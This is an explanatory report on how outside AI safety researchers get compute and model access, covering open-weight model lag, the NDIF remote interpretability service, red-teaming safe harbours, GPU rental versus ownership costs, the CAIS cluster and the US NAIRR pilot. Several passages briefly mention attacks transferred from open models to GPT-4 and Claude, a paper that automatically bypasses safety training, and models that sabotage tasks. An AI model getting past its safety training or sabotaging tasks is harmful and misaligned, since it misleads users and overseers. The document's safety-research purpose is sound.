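A university team that can't access Claude's internals can download an open-weight model that is nearly as capable. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were on average about four months behind the best closed ones, or eight points on an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than that of the model it is catching up with.

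Four months is short for an academic project, which can easily take longer to reach publication. Open models have also become useful for more than answering test questions. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

The true gap is probably longer. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same. Across 17 benchmarks, the gap was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Part of the difference may come from the outside companies that host open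 models for private testing, since faults in their set-ups can lower a model's scores.

Even a lag of eight to ten months would be a small handicap for someone developing a new interpretability method or studying why fine-tuning makes models misbehave. Open models can also help researchers find faults in closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searching for inputs that work against an open model and then trying them on the closed one. But if an attack doesn't carry over, that is only weak evidence that the closed model is safe.

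Two models with the same score can also behave differently, because their developers trained them differently. If a lab reports that its new model almost never sabotages a task, an outside team can't use Qwen to check that claim or to test the filters and monitoring that a company puts around its own model. Open models' lag of a few months matters much more when researchers want to know whether a new model can do something dangerous, because millions of people may be using it by the time an open model catches up. To find out how a behaviour arose in training, researchers may need the training data or intermediate versions of the model, which many open-weight developers don't release either.

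Permission to download a model is also of little use to a team that can't load it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At two bytes each, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 70 H100s, which would cost about $192 an hour at the October 2026 price. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would cut this to 18 chips, still far more than the four that a typical academic can use.

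Researchers were working on small models long before Kimi K3 came out. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25 per cent. Much better open models were already available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that many of these researchers lacked the hardware and engineering to run a bigger model, though some may not have needed one.

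### One loaded model for many researchers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open models loaded on a server and lets researchers run experiments on the models' internals from an ordinary computer. Researchers write the experiments with NNsight, a free software library.

In one of their examples, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to a high value, which makes the model continue with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". On NDIF, the experiment runs as follows:

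1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that name the model, the prompt, the three neurons and their new value, and mark the model's output as something to save. The researcher's computer needs a description of the model's structure but not the weights.
2. NNsight turns these lines into a graph, which records each operation and which other operations it depends on, and sends the graph to NDIF.
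3. The server passes the graph to the chips that already hold the model. If the model is so large that its weights are spread over several machines, each machine receives the whole graph and applies it to its own share of the model.
4. The model processes the prompt. When it reaches the chosen layer, the server sets the three neurons to their new value, and the later layers continue from there.
5. The server keeps only the results that the researcher marked, and the researcher's computer downloads them.

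More formally, the model's own computation consists of values $V$ and operations $A$, and the researcher's experiment adds values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of links connect them:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The links in $\mathcal{G}$ carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and those in $\mathcal{S}$ carry results back into the model. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can't use the output of a late layer to change an earlier one in the same pass. The added operations disappear when the experiment ends, so the next user gets the original model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Anthropic's internal tool Garçon instead lets researchers run any code they like, so each of them needs a separate copy of the model for safety.

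Returning only the marked results saves a lot of time. For example, if a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, its internal activity on 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens would come to two terabytes. Sending it all over a 60-megabyte-per-second connection, the speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, would take more than nine hours. If the researcher only wants to know how much each answer's probability changed, the server can calculate this and send back 1,000 numbers.

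### How much sharing saves

A loaded model occupies its chips whether or not anyone is using it. Suppose $k$ teams each want a model available for $T$ hours, one copy needs $m$ chips, and each team's experiments keep it busy for $\tau$ hours. With separate copies, the teams use $kmT$ GPU-hours. With one shared copy they use $mT$, as long as the experiments fit into the time available:

$$k\tau \le T$$

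Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which fits on eight Nvidia H200s with 141 gigabytes each. If 20 teams each load their own copy for an eight-hour day and each run experiments for a total of 15 minutes, they use 1,280 GPU-hours. With one shared copy, they use 64. The chips do the same arithmetic either way, so sharing only removes time they would have spent idle with the weights loaded.

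The savings shrink as the teams use the model more. Once each of the 20 teams needs the model for more than 24 minutes a day, one copy is no longer enough, and if every team needs it all day, sharing saves nothing. A team that fine-tunes all of a model's weights also needs its own copy, because nobody else wants the changed version.

Teams could instead unload the model between experiments, but they would have to reload it each time. On a machine with H100s, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed about six seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to run a standard experiment on 32 prompts. Loading time grew nearly in proportion to model size, while using the remote server added a roughly constant delay. In their tests, the server was faster for models with three billion parameters or more.

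### NDIF in use

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million to set up NDIF. NDIF runs on chips in Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois that NSF also supports. It is now open and free, but only to researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. People who don't write code can use Workbench, a browser version of NDIF.

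NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200s and six machines with four A40s each, or 32 GPUs in total. In mid-2026 the same page listed Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as "hot". It listed Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm", presumably meaning that the server has to load them before use. The H200 machine doesn't have enough memory to hold both of these at once, even with R1 at one byte per parameter. So NDIF has to swap its largest models in and out, although they would benefit most from staying loaded.

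These models are also old. R1 came out in January 2025. Even its May 2025 update scores 142 on Epoch AI's index, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Someone who used R1 on NDIF in mid-2026 was more than a year behind the best closed models, rather than four months. Users can ask for other open models, but Kimi K3 would not fit on the H200 machine even at half a byte per parameter. More chips would help, and because so many people share NDIF's chips, each one would probably do more good there than in a single team's lab.

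NDIF reports more than 110 published papers that used the service or NNsight. This suggests that the tools are useful, but it doesn't show how much research depended on the service, because the count includes papers by people who ran NNsight on their own machines.

NDIF serves no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could run the same system on its own servers and let researchers experiment on its models without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal results, such as the product of a layer's weights and its inputs, might let someone reconstruct the weights. The company would therefore need rules on which values researchers can save, and some way to settle disputes when it refuses a request.

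### GovAI's proposal for a national host

Anderljung and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed in 2022 that the planned US national research programme host models as well as provide compute. Researchers would use the models through an API flexible enough for fine-tuning and interpretability, and could also spend their public compute budgets on models hosted elsewhere. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply to use those with a high potential for misuse.

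Once somebody else has paid to train a model, a funder can support many small studies of it. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a typical study of bias in GPT-3 needed less than $100 of compute. Training Gopher, a large model of the time, cost about $9.5 million, which would have paid for five such studies by every AI PhD student in the United States. The comparison doesn't cover all safety research, because a study that trained a model or ran long agent tests would cost much more.

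They expected the hardest part to be persuading companies to provide their models. They suggested paying the companies or appealing to their interest in public trust, and starting with models from academics, who have less reason to refuse. NDIF has since carried out much of the academic part of this plan for open models, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists it among the projects that use the national programme's resources. Other institutions have set up simpler services, including one at a US national laboratory that offers models from Google, Meta and OpenAI (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). Hosting has proved the easier half of the proposal, while access to the internals of closed models still depends on each company.

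### Shared software and the people who maintain it

AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, saves researchers from building the software to run every test. A test has a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them, and a way of scoring the results. A researcher can run the same test on another model by changing one setting, or replace the scoring without changing the rest.

Common software also makes results easier to compare. *How far behind are open models* examines where the scores for its 17 benchmarks came from. Only six had scores from a single independent evaluator under comparable conditions. Epoch AI ran three of those six in Inspect, with 8 or 16 repeats per model. Most MMLU scores, by contrast, came from the developers, who gave their models different numbers of worked examples. Inspect makes a developer's settings easier for others to copy, though it can't stop the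 developer from choosing favourable ones.

Interpretability researchers can read and change a model's activity with TransformerLens, NNsight, pyvene or baukit. TransformerLens works only on language models with the usual transformer design, while NNsight works on any network written in PyTorch, the most common software for building them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that the tools ran at similar speeds on a single machine, except that TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model. A team with its own chips can therefore choose a tool based on its features.

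Keeping these models running takes engineers. A model spread over many chips can fail if one chip does, and each new model may need changes to the software that divides it up. NDIF lists three software engineers on its team. Renting eight H100s for a year at the October 2026 price would cost about $192,000, probably less than those three engineers. A funder that paid only for the chips would leave out one of the service's larger expenses.

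A central team can do this work once for everybody. Researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto used to load open models themselves, as separate jobs with time limits. In 2026 the institute's engineers began keeping a set of models running permanently for everyone there. A student can now start an experiment without first learning how to divide a model across several machines.

### Permission to run the test

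A researcher with an API account, good software and plenty of credits may still not be allowed to run a safety test, because its harmful requests can break the AI company's terms of service. The company can enforce those terms by closing the researcher's account partway through a study or threatening to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect people from lawsuits if they test models in good faith and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from closure. Researchers would need both, because protection from lawsuits doesn't guarantee access to the models, and vice versa.

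People who want to misuse a model may claim to be researchers, so a company has to judge who is acting in good faith. It also has an interest in deciding against researchers who embarrass it. The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not have sole discretion over this judgment, which Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time. An outside reviewer could decide instead, but that would take time and money, and the reviewer would need to know enough to tell a serious test from an excuse for misuse.

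Since then, labs have mostly widened access by inviting particular organisations. An invitation gives METR permission, but it doesn't protect a PhD student whom no lab has heard of, and who may be the first to notice something wrong. Open-weight models avoid part of the problem, since someone who runs a model on their own machine has no account that a lab could suspend. But these models come with licences, and Epoch AI classifies some of the licences, including the one for Google's Gemma 4, as restricting how people may use the model.

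## Cash, credits or machines

A researcher with permission to use an open model still needs hardware to run it on. A charity can give cash, cloud credits, time on a cluster, or a machine to keep. These differ in what the recipient can do with them and in who loses out if chips sit idle or rental prices rise.

| Form of support | Can it pay for staff? | Who is left with idle chips? | Who bears a rise in rental prices? |
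|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted cash | Yes | Nobody, if the recipient rents by the hour | The recipient |
| Grant with a compute budget | Only the part outside that budget | Nobody, if the recipient rents by the hour | The recipient |
| Compute credits | No | Nobody, though unused credits may expire | The recipient |
| Rented shared cluster | No | The charity | The charity, when its contract ends |
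| Owned shared cluster | No | The charity | Nobody, until the chips need replacing |
| Small machine owned by the researcher | No | The researcher | Nobody, until the machine needs replacing |

### The case for cash

Recipients usually know better than a funder what is holding up their work. A team that is short of supervisors can hire one with cash but not with credits. If a team budgets for a 70-billion-parameter model and then finds that a smaller one will do, cash also lets it spend the savings on something else.

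One commenter in *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, would give very little extra charitable money to experiments that need compute. AI companies already run many of them, and the commenter doesn't expect them to work because of a possible "sharp left turn". In this scenario, an AI system's abilities might suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not, so experiments on earlier systems would reveal little about it. Donors who accept this argument would do better to give cash to theorists.

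Another commenter there argues that needing $10,000 of compute is very unlikely to make a good project not worth doing, since its staff typically cost far more. This argument applies to most fine-tuning studies, so funders needn't think hard about small compute budgets, but it doesn't settle whether to pay for something like the $476,000 contract behind the biology-filtering study.

A charity may be able to get compute more cheaply than its recipients can, because it buys in bulk. Suppose, for illustration, that a team would spend $30,000 of a $100,000 cash grant on compute, and that the charity can get a 25 per cent discount. If the charity spends $30,000 on compute for the team and gives it the other $70,000 as cash, the team gets $40,000 worth of compute and loses nothing. If the charity spends the whole $100,000 on compute, the team gets $133,000 worth but has no cash to pay people to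 run experiments. A discount is therefore a good reason to supply the compute a team would have bought anyway, but not to supply much more.

Cash also passes through the recipient's institution. If a university charges overheads of 50 per cent on direct research costs, only about $67,000 of a $100,000 grant is left for the research. A professor also has to buy through the university's purchasing office and hire engineers on the university's pay scale. A charity that runs a shared service can sign the cloud contract itself and pay engineers what they would earn elsewhere.

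The cost of engineers is a good reason to share machines. If one engineer costs $200,000 a year and looks after a single server with eight chips, that adds $2.85 to the cost of every chip-hour, which is more than the October 2026 hourly price of renting an H100. Spread over 256 chips, the same salary adds 9 cents. A cluster that size would need more than one engineer, but not one for each of its 32 servers.

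Compute is sometimes unavailable at short notice, even to teams with money. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out, and some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. An advertised price doesn't guarantee that chips are available, because providers of hourly rentals tend to leave their prices unchanged for long periods, even when they run out. A team with a cash grant and a conference deadline might have been unable to rent chips in time, while a team with time on a reserved cluster could have kept working.

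### "Just Compute"

By June 2025, a user called tylermjohn had posted *Just Compute* on the Effective Altruism Forum. It proposes a charity that would buy the latest chips and let academics and nonprofits apply to use them for AI safety, ethics, science and other socially useful work. The founder would try to raise billions of dollars. Researchers could do good work without joining a frontier lab. Donors could earmark their gifts for a particular field, perhaps with a fixed share going to whatever the charity thought most important.

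The first person to reply asked why one organisation should both run a data centre and judge grant applications. They also asked why applicants would prefer time on its machines to money they could spend on any cloud, or on something other than compute. tylermjohn agreed that running a data centre probably made no sense because the overhead would be far too high. The original reasons for running one were to keep compute available and to take chips from the labs instead of from other cloud customers.

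tylermjohn was less worried that academics might prefer to spend the money on something else, arguing that a specialised charity would be efficient to run and easy to explain to donors. If donors would pay for chips but would not otherwise give to safety research, then the cash alternative doesn't exist, and even an inefficient gift of compute is better than nothing. But a donor who was already going to fund safety research gains nothing from a clearer sales pitch.

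Another objection was that donors would rather support their favourite research than a mixture. A reply in the thread was that most major donors lack the time or expertise to vet research and prefer to leave it to someone else. That is a good argument for an expert grantmaker, but the grantmaker could give out cash just as well.

### Buying compute before it gets dearer

One participant in the thread gave a different reason to buy chips. If AI systems can soon automate valuable research, an hour on a GPU could be worth much more than it costs now. Ordinary credits are amounts of money, so they would not rise in value with it, but a charity that owned chips could still use them for as many hours as before.

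Prices in 2026 seem to support this. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rental prices had risen since January by 160 per cent for H200s, 120 per cent for B200s and 35 per cent for H100s. A charity that set aside $100,000 in January for H200 time would have needed $260,000 to buy the same hours later in the year.

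Longer records show less dramatic price changes. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices for three groups of chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour. For older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but part of that rise comes from the addition of more expensive chips such as the B300, which was not on sale in October 2024. A charity that bought chips as an investment in 2024 could have done well or badly, depending on which ones it chose.

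The same participant wondered whether there were simpler ways to bet on GPU prices than Nvidia's shares. Those shares are an imperfect way to do so. They fell 7.6 per cent in the month when Andreessen Horowitz published its figures, partly because investors doubted that data centre companies would earn enough on their spending.

A long rental contract fixes the price without requiring the renter to run a data centre, but small groups often can't sign one. Tunguz (2026) reports that in April 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 per cent and its minimum contract from one year to three. A nonprofit on a one-year grant can't commit to three years, but a large charity could sign the contract and divide the chips among many groups. SemiAnalysis reports that some commercial renters already sublet parts of their clusters.

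### Whether a charity could slow the labs

*Just Compute* also claims that buying chips would slow frontier AI, because the labs are short of compute and could not use the chips the charity held. But a $1 billion purchase would equal only 0.14 per cent of the roughly $725 billion that Tom's Hardware reported Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026, and other companies are buying chips too.

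Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for rented computing, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $3.99 million for a rack of 72 GB300 chips. At that price, $1 billion would buy the charity about 18,000 chips. SemiAnalysis describes single contracts between labs and neoclouds for 24,000 to 48,000 of these chips, or more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. If a GB300 chip counts as two and a half H100s, the charity's purchase would equal about two days of those shipments in computing power.

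Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the charity took 0.14 per cent of a year's supply, growth would make up for it in

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1 - 0.0014)}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.0015\ \text{years}$$

or a little over half a day. If only half of the $725 billion goes on chips, the delay would be about a day.

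Even this assumes that the labs would be the ones to lose access to chips. According to SemiAnalysis, labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, where they reserve huge amounts of capacity early, while most other customers rent for shorter periods. If the charity rented chips for a year, it would mostly be taking them from start-ups and other researchers. Buying new chips would compete with the labs more directly, but manufacturers might respond by making more. A billion dollars is nearly 28 times Redwood Research's $36 million grant, so the research itself would have to justify the expense.

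### Renting and owning

The cost of a useful hour on an owned chip is

$$c = \frac{P/L + r}{u}$$

where $P$ is the purchase price, $L$ is the chip's working life in hours, $r$ is the running cost per hour and $u$ is utilisation, the share of available hours that researchers use. For illustration, take a $35,000 chip that lasts four years, or 35,040 hours, and costs 50 cents an hour to run. A useful hour costs $2.14 at 70 per cent utilisation and $4.28 at 35 per cent.

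The purchase price in that example is too low for a working machine. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July, but a card can't run without a server. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* puts the price of a complete eight-chip system at $400,000 or more, or at least $50,000 per chip. Both companies sell cloud computing, so they have an interest in making ownership look expensive.

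The running cost of 50 cents per chip per hour is still an assumption. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 13 cents per chip per hour. The remaining 37 cents has to cover cooling, space and repairs, but it does not include engineers' pay.

| Cost per useful H100-hour | 90% utilisation | 70% | 50% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
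| Owned, $35,000 per chip (illustration) | $1.67 | $2.14 | $3.00 | $4.28 |
| Owned, $50,000 per chip | $2.14 | $2.75 | $3.85 | $5.51 |
| One-year contract at $2.35 (March 2026) | $2.61 | $3.36 | $4.70 | $6.71 |
| Rented only when needed, at $2.74 | $2.74 | $2.74 | $2.74 | $2.74 |
| Rented only when needed, at $3.53 | $3.53 | $3.53 | $3.53 | $3.53 |

At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74, owning becomes cheaper than hourly rental once researchers use the chips about 70 per cent of the time. At the median advertised price of $3.53, which a small team is more likely to pay, the break-even point is 55 per cent. A lone researcher who runs experiments only during the day on weekdays won't reach either level of use.

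The choice between owning chips and taking a one-year contract depends on how long the chips stay useful. Utilisation doesn't affect it, because the group pays for idle hours in both cases. An owned chip costs $1.93 per available hour if it stays useful for four years, compared with $2.35 under the contract. If it stays useful for only three years, it costs $2.40, slightly more than the contract.

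If the owner could resell each $50,000 chip for $15,000 after four years, the cost at 70 per cent utilisation would fall back to $2.14. That resale price may be realistic, since Andreessen Horowitz found that every chip it tracked rented for at least 9 per cent more than it would have if chips lost value evenly over six years. But an owner who counts on resale is assuming that the shortage will last.

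A Chinese price quote makes buying look less favourable. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an H100 server on sale for 3.4 million yuan, while the highest monthly rent for one in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan. At that rent, a buyer would need 40 months of continuous use to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity. This is one quote from a different market, and SMM warns against reading much into it.

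Owning looks better with the newest chips. At $3.99 million for a rack of 72, a GB300 chip costs about $55,400. If it lasts four years and costs 75 cents an hour to run, each hour of use costs $3.33 at 70 per cent utilisation and $6.66 at 35 per cent. The closely related B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, so a charity could leave its racks idle nearly two-thirds of the time and still pay less than if it rented. However, the smallest purchase is almost $4 million, and a rack needs liquid cooling and more than 100 kilowatts of power, which few university machine rooms can provide. Systems shipping from early 2027 may cost about 17 per cent more, according to a report in *The Information* cited by Akash Network.

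### Why sharing raises utilisation

One group's demand goes up and down, so if it buys enough chips for its busy weeks, they will stand idle in quiet ones. Several groups that share a cluster can even this out. Suppose each of $n$ groups needs $\mu$ chips on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two groups' needs is $\rho$. A cluster that can meet total demand up to two standard deviations above the average needs

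$$n\mu + 2\sigma\sqrt{n\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

chips. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ both be 4. One group alone needs 12 chips and uses a third of them on average. Twenty groups whose needs are unrelated can share 116 chips at 69 per cent utilisation, which brings the cost of a useful H100-hour down from $5.78 to about $2.79.

Researchers in the same field tend to be busy at the same time because they submit papers to the same conferences. If the correlation between groups' demand is 0.3, the twenty groups need 173 chips, utilisation drops to 46 per cent, and a useful hour costs $4.16. A queue helps by moving some work to quieter weeks, but it makes people wait. Commercial clouds have an advantage because they serve far more customers, most of whom don't work to these conference deadlines.

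### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set up its cluster because large models were expensive and awkward to run, which kept many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work. The cluster existed by March 2023, when the center's website offered safety researchers 256 A100 chips, according to a copy of the site cited in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*.

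The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) rents its hardware. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 servers on Oracle's cloud, each with eight A100s, for a total of 256 chips, with a fast network between the servers and 870 terabytes of storage. The page also mentions Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, so it still described a cluster of that size then or later. By November 2026, CAIS was describing a cluster of 80 chips. Neither page explains the reduction. A charity that rents can shrink its cluster by letting part of a contract lapse, without having to find a buyer for the chips as an owner would.

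Sarı's October 2024 median price for chips of that age was $1.35 an hour per chip. At that price, 256 of them would cost about $3 million a year. The true cost was probably different, since the median also covers newer chips and CAIS may have negotiated a discount.

The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* was mainly for professors because capacity was limited, though others could also apply. The collaborators it lists include faculty at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and Tübingen. Many of them may have had other ways to get compute, although safety researchers can't always use their university's cluster.

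Under the rules of the Center for AI Safety, people could use the cluster only for safety projects that its staff had approved:

- The lead researcher could add up to four collaborators, and more with permission.
- Access lasted for one or two periods of about four months, which ended in early February, June and October, after the deadlines of three large conferences.
- At each of these points the lead researcher had to report on progress to keep access, and could ask for an extension.
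- Early-career researchers and people in training programmes usually got limited access to certain servers.
- CAIS could suspend anyone who used the cluster for an unapproved project.

Projects that made models generally more capable were out of scope, even if doing so made them safer. The rule is hard to apply neatly. For example, CAIS lists *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* among the papers produced with the cluster, and judging by its title, that paper is about making models work better.

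Approved teams had no fixed limit on chips or chip-hours. The scheduling program SLURM put waiting jobs in order. A job moved up the longer it waited and down if it needed many chips or if its group had recently used a lot of the cluster, so a group that asked for more chips than it needed would wait longer next time. No job could run for more than 48 hours without permission. CAIS also warned that reserving chips before conference deadlines might be impossible, which is the correlation problem described above.

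The queue suited short jobs, such as fine-tuning runs of an hour or two, much better than long ones. A training run like those in the biology-filtering study takes about 15,600 H100-hours, or roughly 47,000 A100-hours, because A100s are about a third as fast. That is almost eight days on all 256 chips or 24 days on 80. A team could have saved its progress and resubmitted the job every two days, but the scheduler would have kept pushing it back.

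CAIS also provided services that a team with cloud credits would have had to arrange for itself. It kept popular models in shared storage so that users didn't have to download their own copies, and it usually added new ones within a day of a request. It also ran a help desk on Slack. Each user got 500 gigabytes of storage by default, enough for three copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, and could apply for more. Large interpretability projects would still have been impossible, because the whole cluster's storage would have held only about 4 per cent of the data that Google DeepMind stored for *Gemma Scope*.

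By CAIS's count, the cluster has supported about 100 papers, which together have more than 2,500 citations. One showed how to bypass the safety training of GPT-4 and other models automatically. Another, *DecodingTrust*, tested GPT models for problems such as toxicity, bias and leaks of private information, and won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023. These are serious results, but the paper count doesn't show how much of this research depended on the cluster, since some of these teams would have found chips elsewhere.

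If CAIS had paid $3 million a year from March 2023 to November 2026, the cluster would have cost about $110,000 per paper. It shrank at some point, so CAIS may have spent much less. Even $110,000 would not be excessive, because salaries for several researchers working on a paper for a few months can easily add up to that much.

According to CAIS, more than 150 researchers actively use the cluster, which has 80 A100s, or about one for every two researchers. Nobody needs chips all the time, but the ratio helps explain why CAIS no longer accepts outside applications. Someone starting a safety project now can't plan on using the cluster, and its chips are also two generations behind the newest.

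Charities can build something much larger. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Accelerating and Scaling Biological Sciences With AI*, a call for proposals that closed in May 2025, invited biologists to compete for access to a cluster of 1,024 H100s to train models that ordinary university hardware could not handle. At $50,000 per chip, a similar cluster would cost about $51 million today. A cluster of that size could complete one of the biology-filtering runs in 15 hours.

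### Small machines that researchers own

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technology, wants researchers to have their own computers. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* invited proposals for small local clusters, due by October 31, 2026. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. Most would pay for designs, software and trial installations that others could copy, so the programme will directly supply little computing for safety experiments. Suggested projects include a cluster that an ordinary person could set up at home, and software that runs it without expert help.

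Foresight argues that researchers who rely on rented compute risk data leaks, steep price rises and losing access if a cloud company or government decides to give the chips to someone else. It says five companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute.

The security argument for owning machines depends on the research. A team with confidential transcripts from a lab, or with results on how to build weapons, has good reason to keep them on its own hardware, while a team that runs public prompts on a public model has almost nothing to hide from a cloud company. But a machine in someone's home can be easier to steal or break into than one in a guarded data centre, and its owner has to install the security updates.

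Foresight urges people to act while compute is cheaper than it will be next year, but its own timetable makes that difficult. Reviewing applications takes about three months, so successful applicants will probably not hear until the end of January 2027, when the reported 17 per cent price increase on large Nvidia systems may already be in effect.

Low utilisation is a bigger problem for a machine with one owner. Foresight suggests selling idle time through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, or joining a larger community cluster. This could cover some of the cost, but the owner would be running other people's work on a machine bought partly for privacy. Keeping that work separate from the owner's takes the kind of engineering that the programme is meant to make unnecessary.

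### Compute budgets in grants

A $100,000 grant would not buy a complete eight-chip H100 server, but spent entirely on rented H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would pay for about 36,500 hours, enough for two of the biology-filtering runs or a great many fine-tuning experiments. A $30,000 grant would pay for about 11,000 hours, not enough for one such run. Foresight allows overhead of up to 10 per cent of direct research costs, so at least $90,900 of a $100,000 grant goes to direct research. It also asks for an itemised budget and favours applicants who use AI to automate their work over those seeking money for a large team.

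Larger organisations have more room to choose. Redwood Research could spend a tenth of its $36 million grant on renting 150 H100s for a year, nearly twice as many chips as CAIS now has and much faster ones, or on 18 people at $200,000 each. If the funder had fixed the compute budget in advance, Redwood couldn't make that choice, so a funder that isn't sure of the right split should let the recipient move money between compute and salaries.

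The timing of payments also affects how much compute a grant can buy. Foresight usually pays a grant in one lump sum, which lets the recipient buy compute early and lock in the price. For larger, multi-year projects, it may pay in stages as the recipient reaches agreed milestones. If rental prices rise, the later payments buy fewer hours of compute.

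## Public computing programmes

Governments have supplied scientists with supercomputers for decades, and several now run computing programmes for AI research. Their systems can be much larger than the Center for AI Safety's cluster. But most programmes serve every field that uses AI, so a team studying deception in language models has to compete for computing time with teams studying proteins or permafrost. The United Kingdom has also tried a fund that pays only for research on keeping AI systems safe and under control.

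### The American pilot

In 2020 the US Congress ordered a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics some of the chips, data and models that technology companies have. In January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, including $2.25 billion on the resources themselves. More than two years later, as *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) points out, Congress had still not fully authorised or funded it.

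Researchers got a smaller pilot instead. President Biden's executive order on AI required one, and NSF launched it in January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF DoE Award 35 Projects First Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*. The pilot's computing resources had a combined peak speed of about $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second. At the precision normally used for AI, that would match roughly 3,800 H100s.

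The pilot pools machines and services from many organisations. The US Department of Energy contributed time on its Summit supercomputer and on a collection of experimental AI hardware at Argonne National Laboratory. More than 25 private companies and other partners have also taken part, and some choose which subjects their contributions support. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in Azure cloud credits, but only for drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025). The chip-design topic mentioned "trustworthy agentic systems", but a team studying whether agents sabotage their tasks would have needed to seek other resources in the pilot.

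According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, requests submitted by the 15th of each month get a decision by the end of that month, and successful projects last a year. Someone who just misses the cut-off would wait about six weeks. The call is open to researchers at American institutions, including nonprofits, and to start-ups with federal grants, though some machines have their own rules. Applicants need an institutional email address, so an independent researcher with only a Gmail account can't apply.

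NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* sets out six criteria for the first call. Proposals had to fit the theme, be ready to start, use a feasible method and show a need for large-scale computing. Reviewers also considered how much compute the project would use and how much the team already knew about running work on supercomputers. This last criterion favours groups that have had access to a supercomputer before, though it is reasonable to expect teams to be able to operate one.

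### How much of it went to safety

The first call asked for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35 projects, eight of which got time on the department's systems, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) lists some of their subjects, including the safety and security of language models, thawing permafrost, agricultural pests and a foundation model for aquatic science. The call therefore also supported a good deal of research that used AI to study something else.

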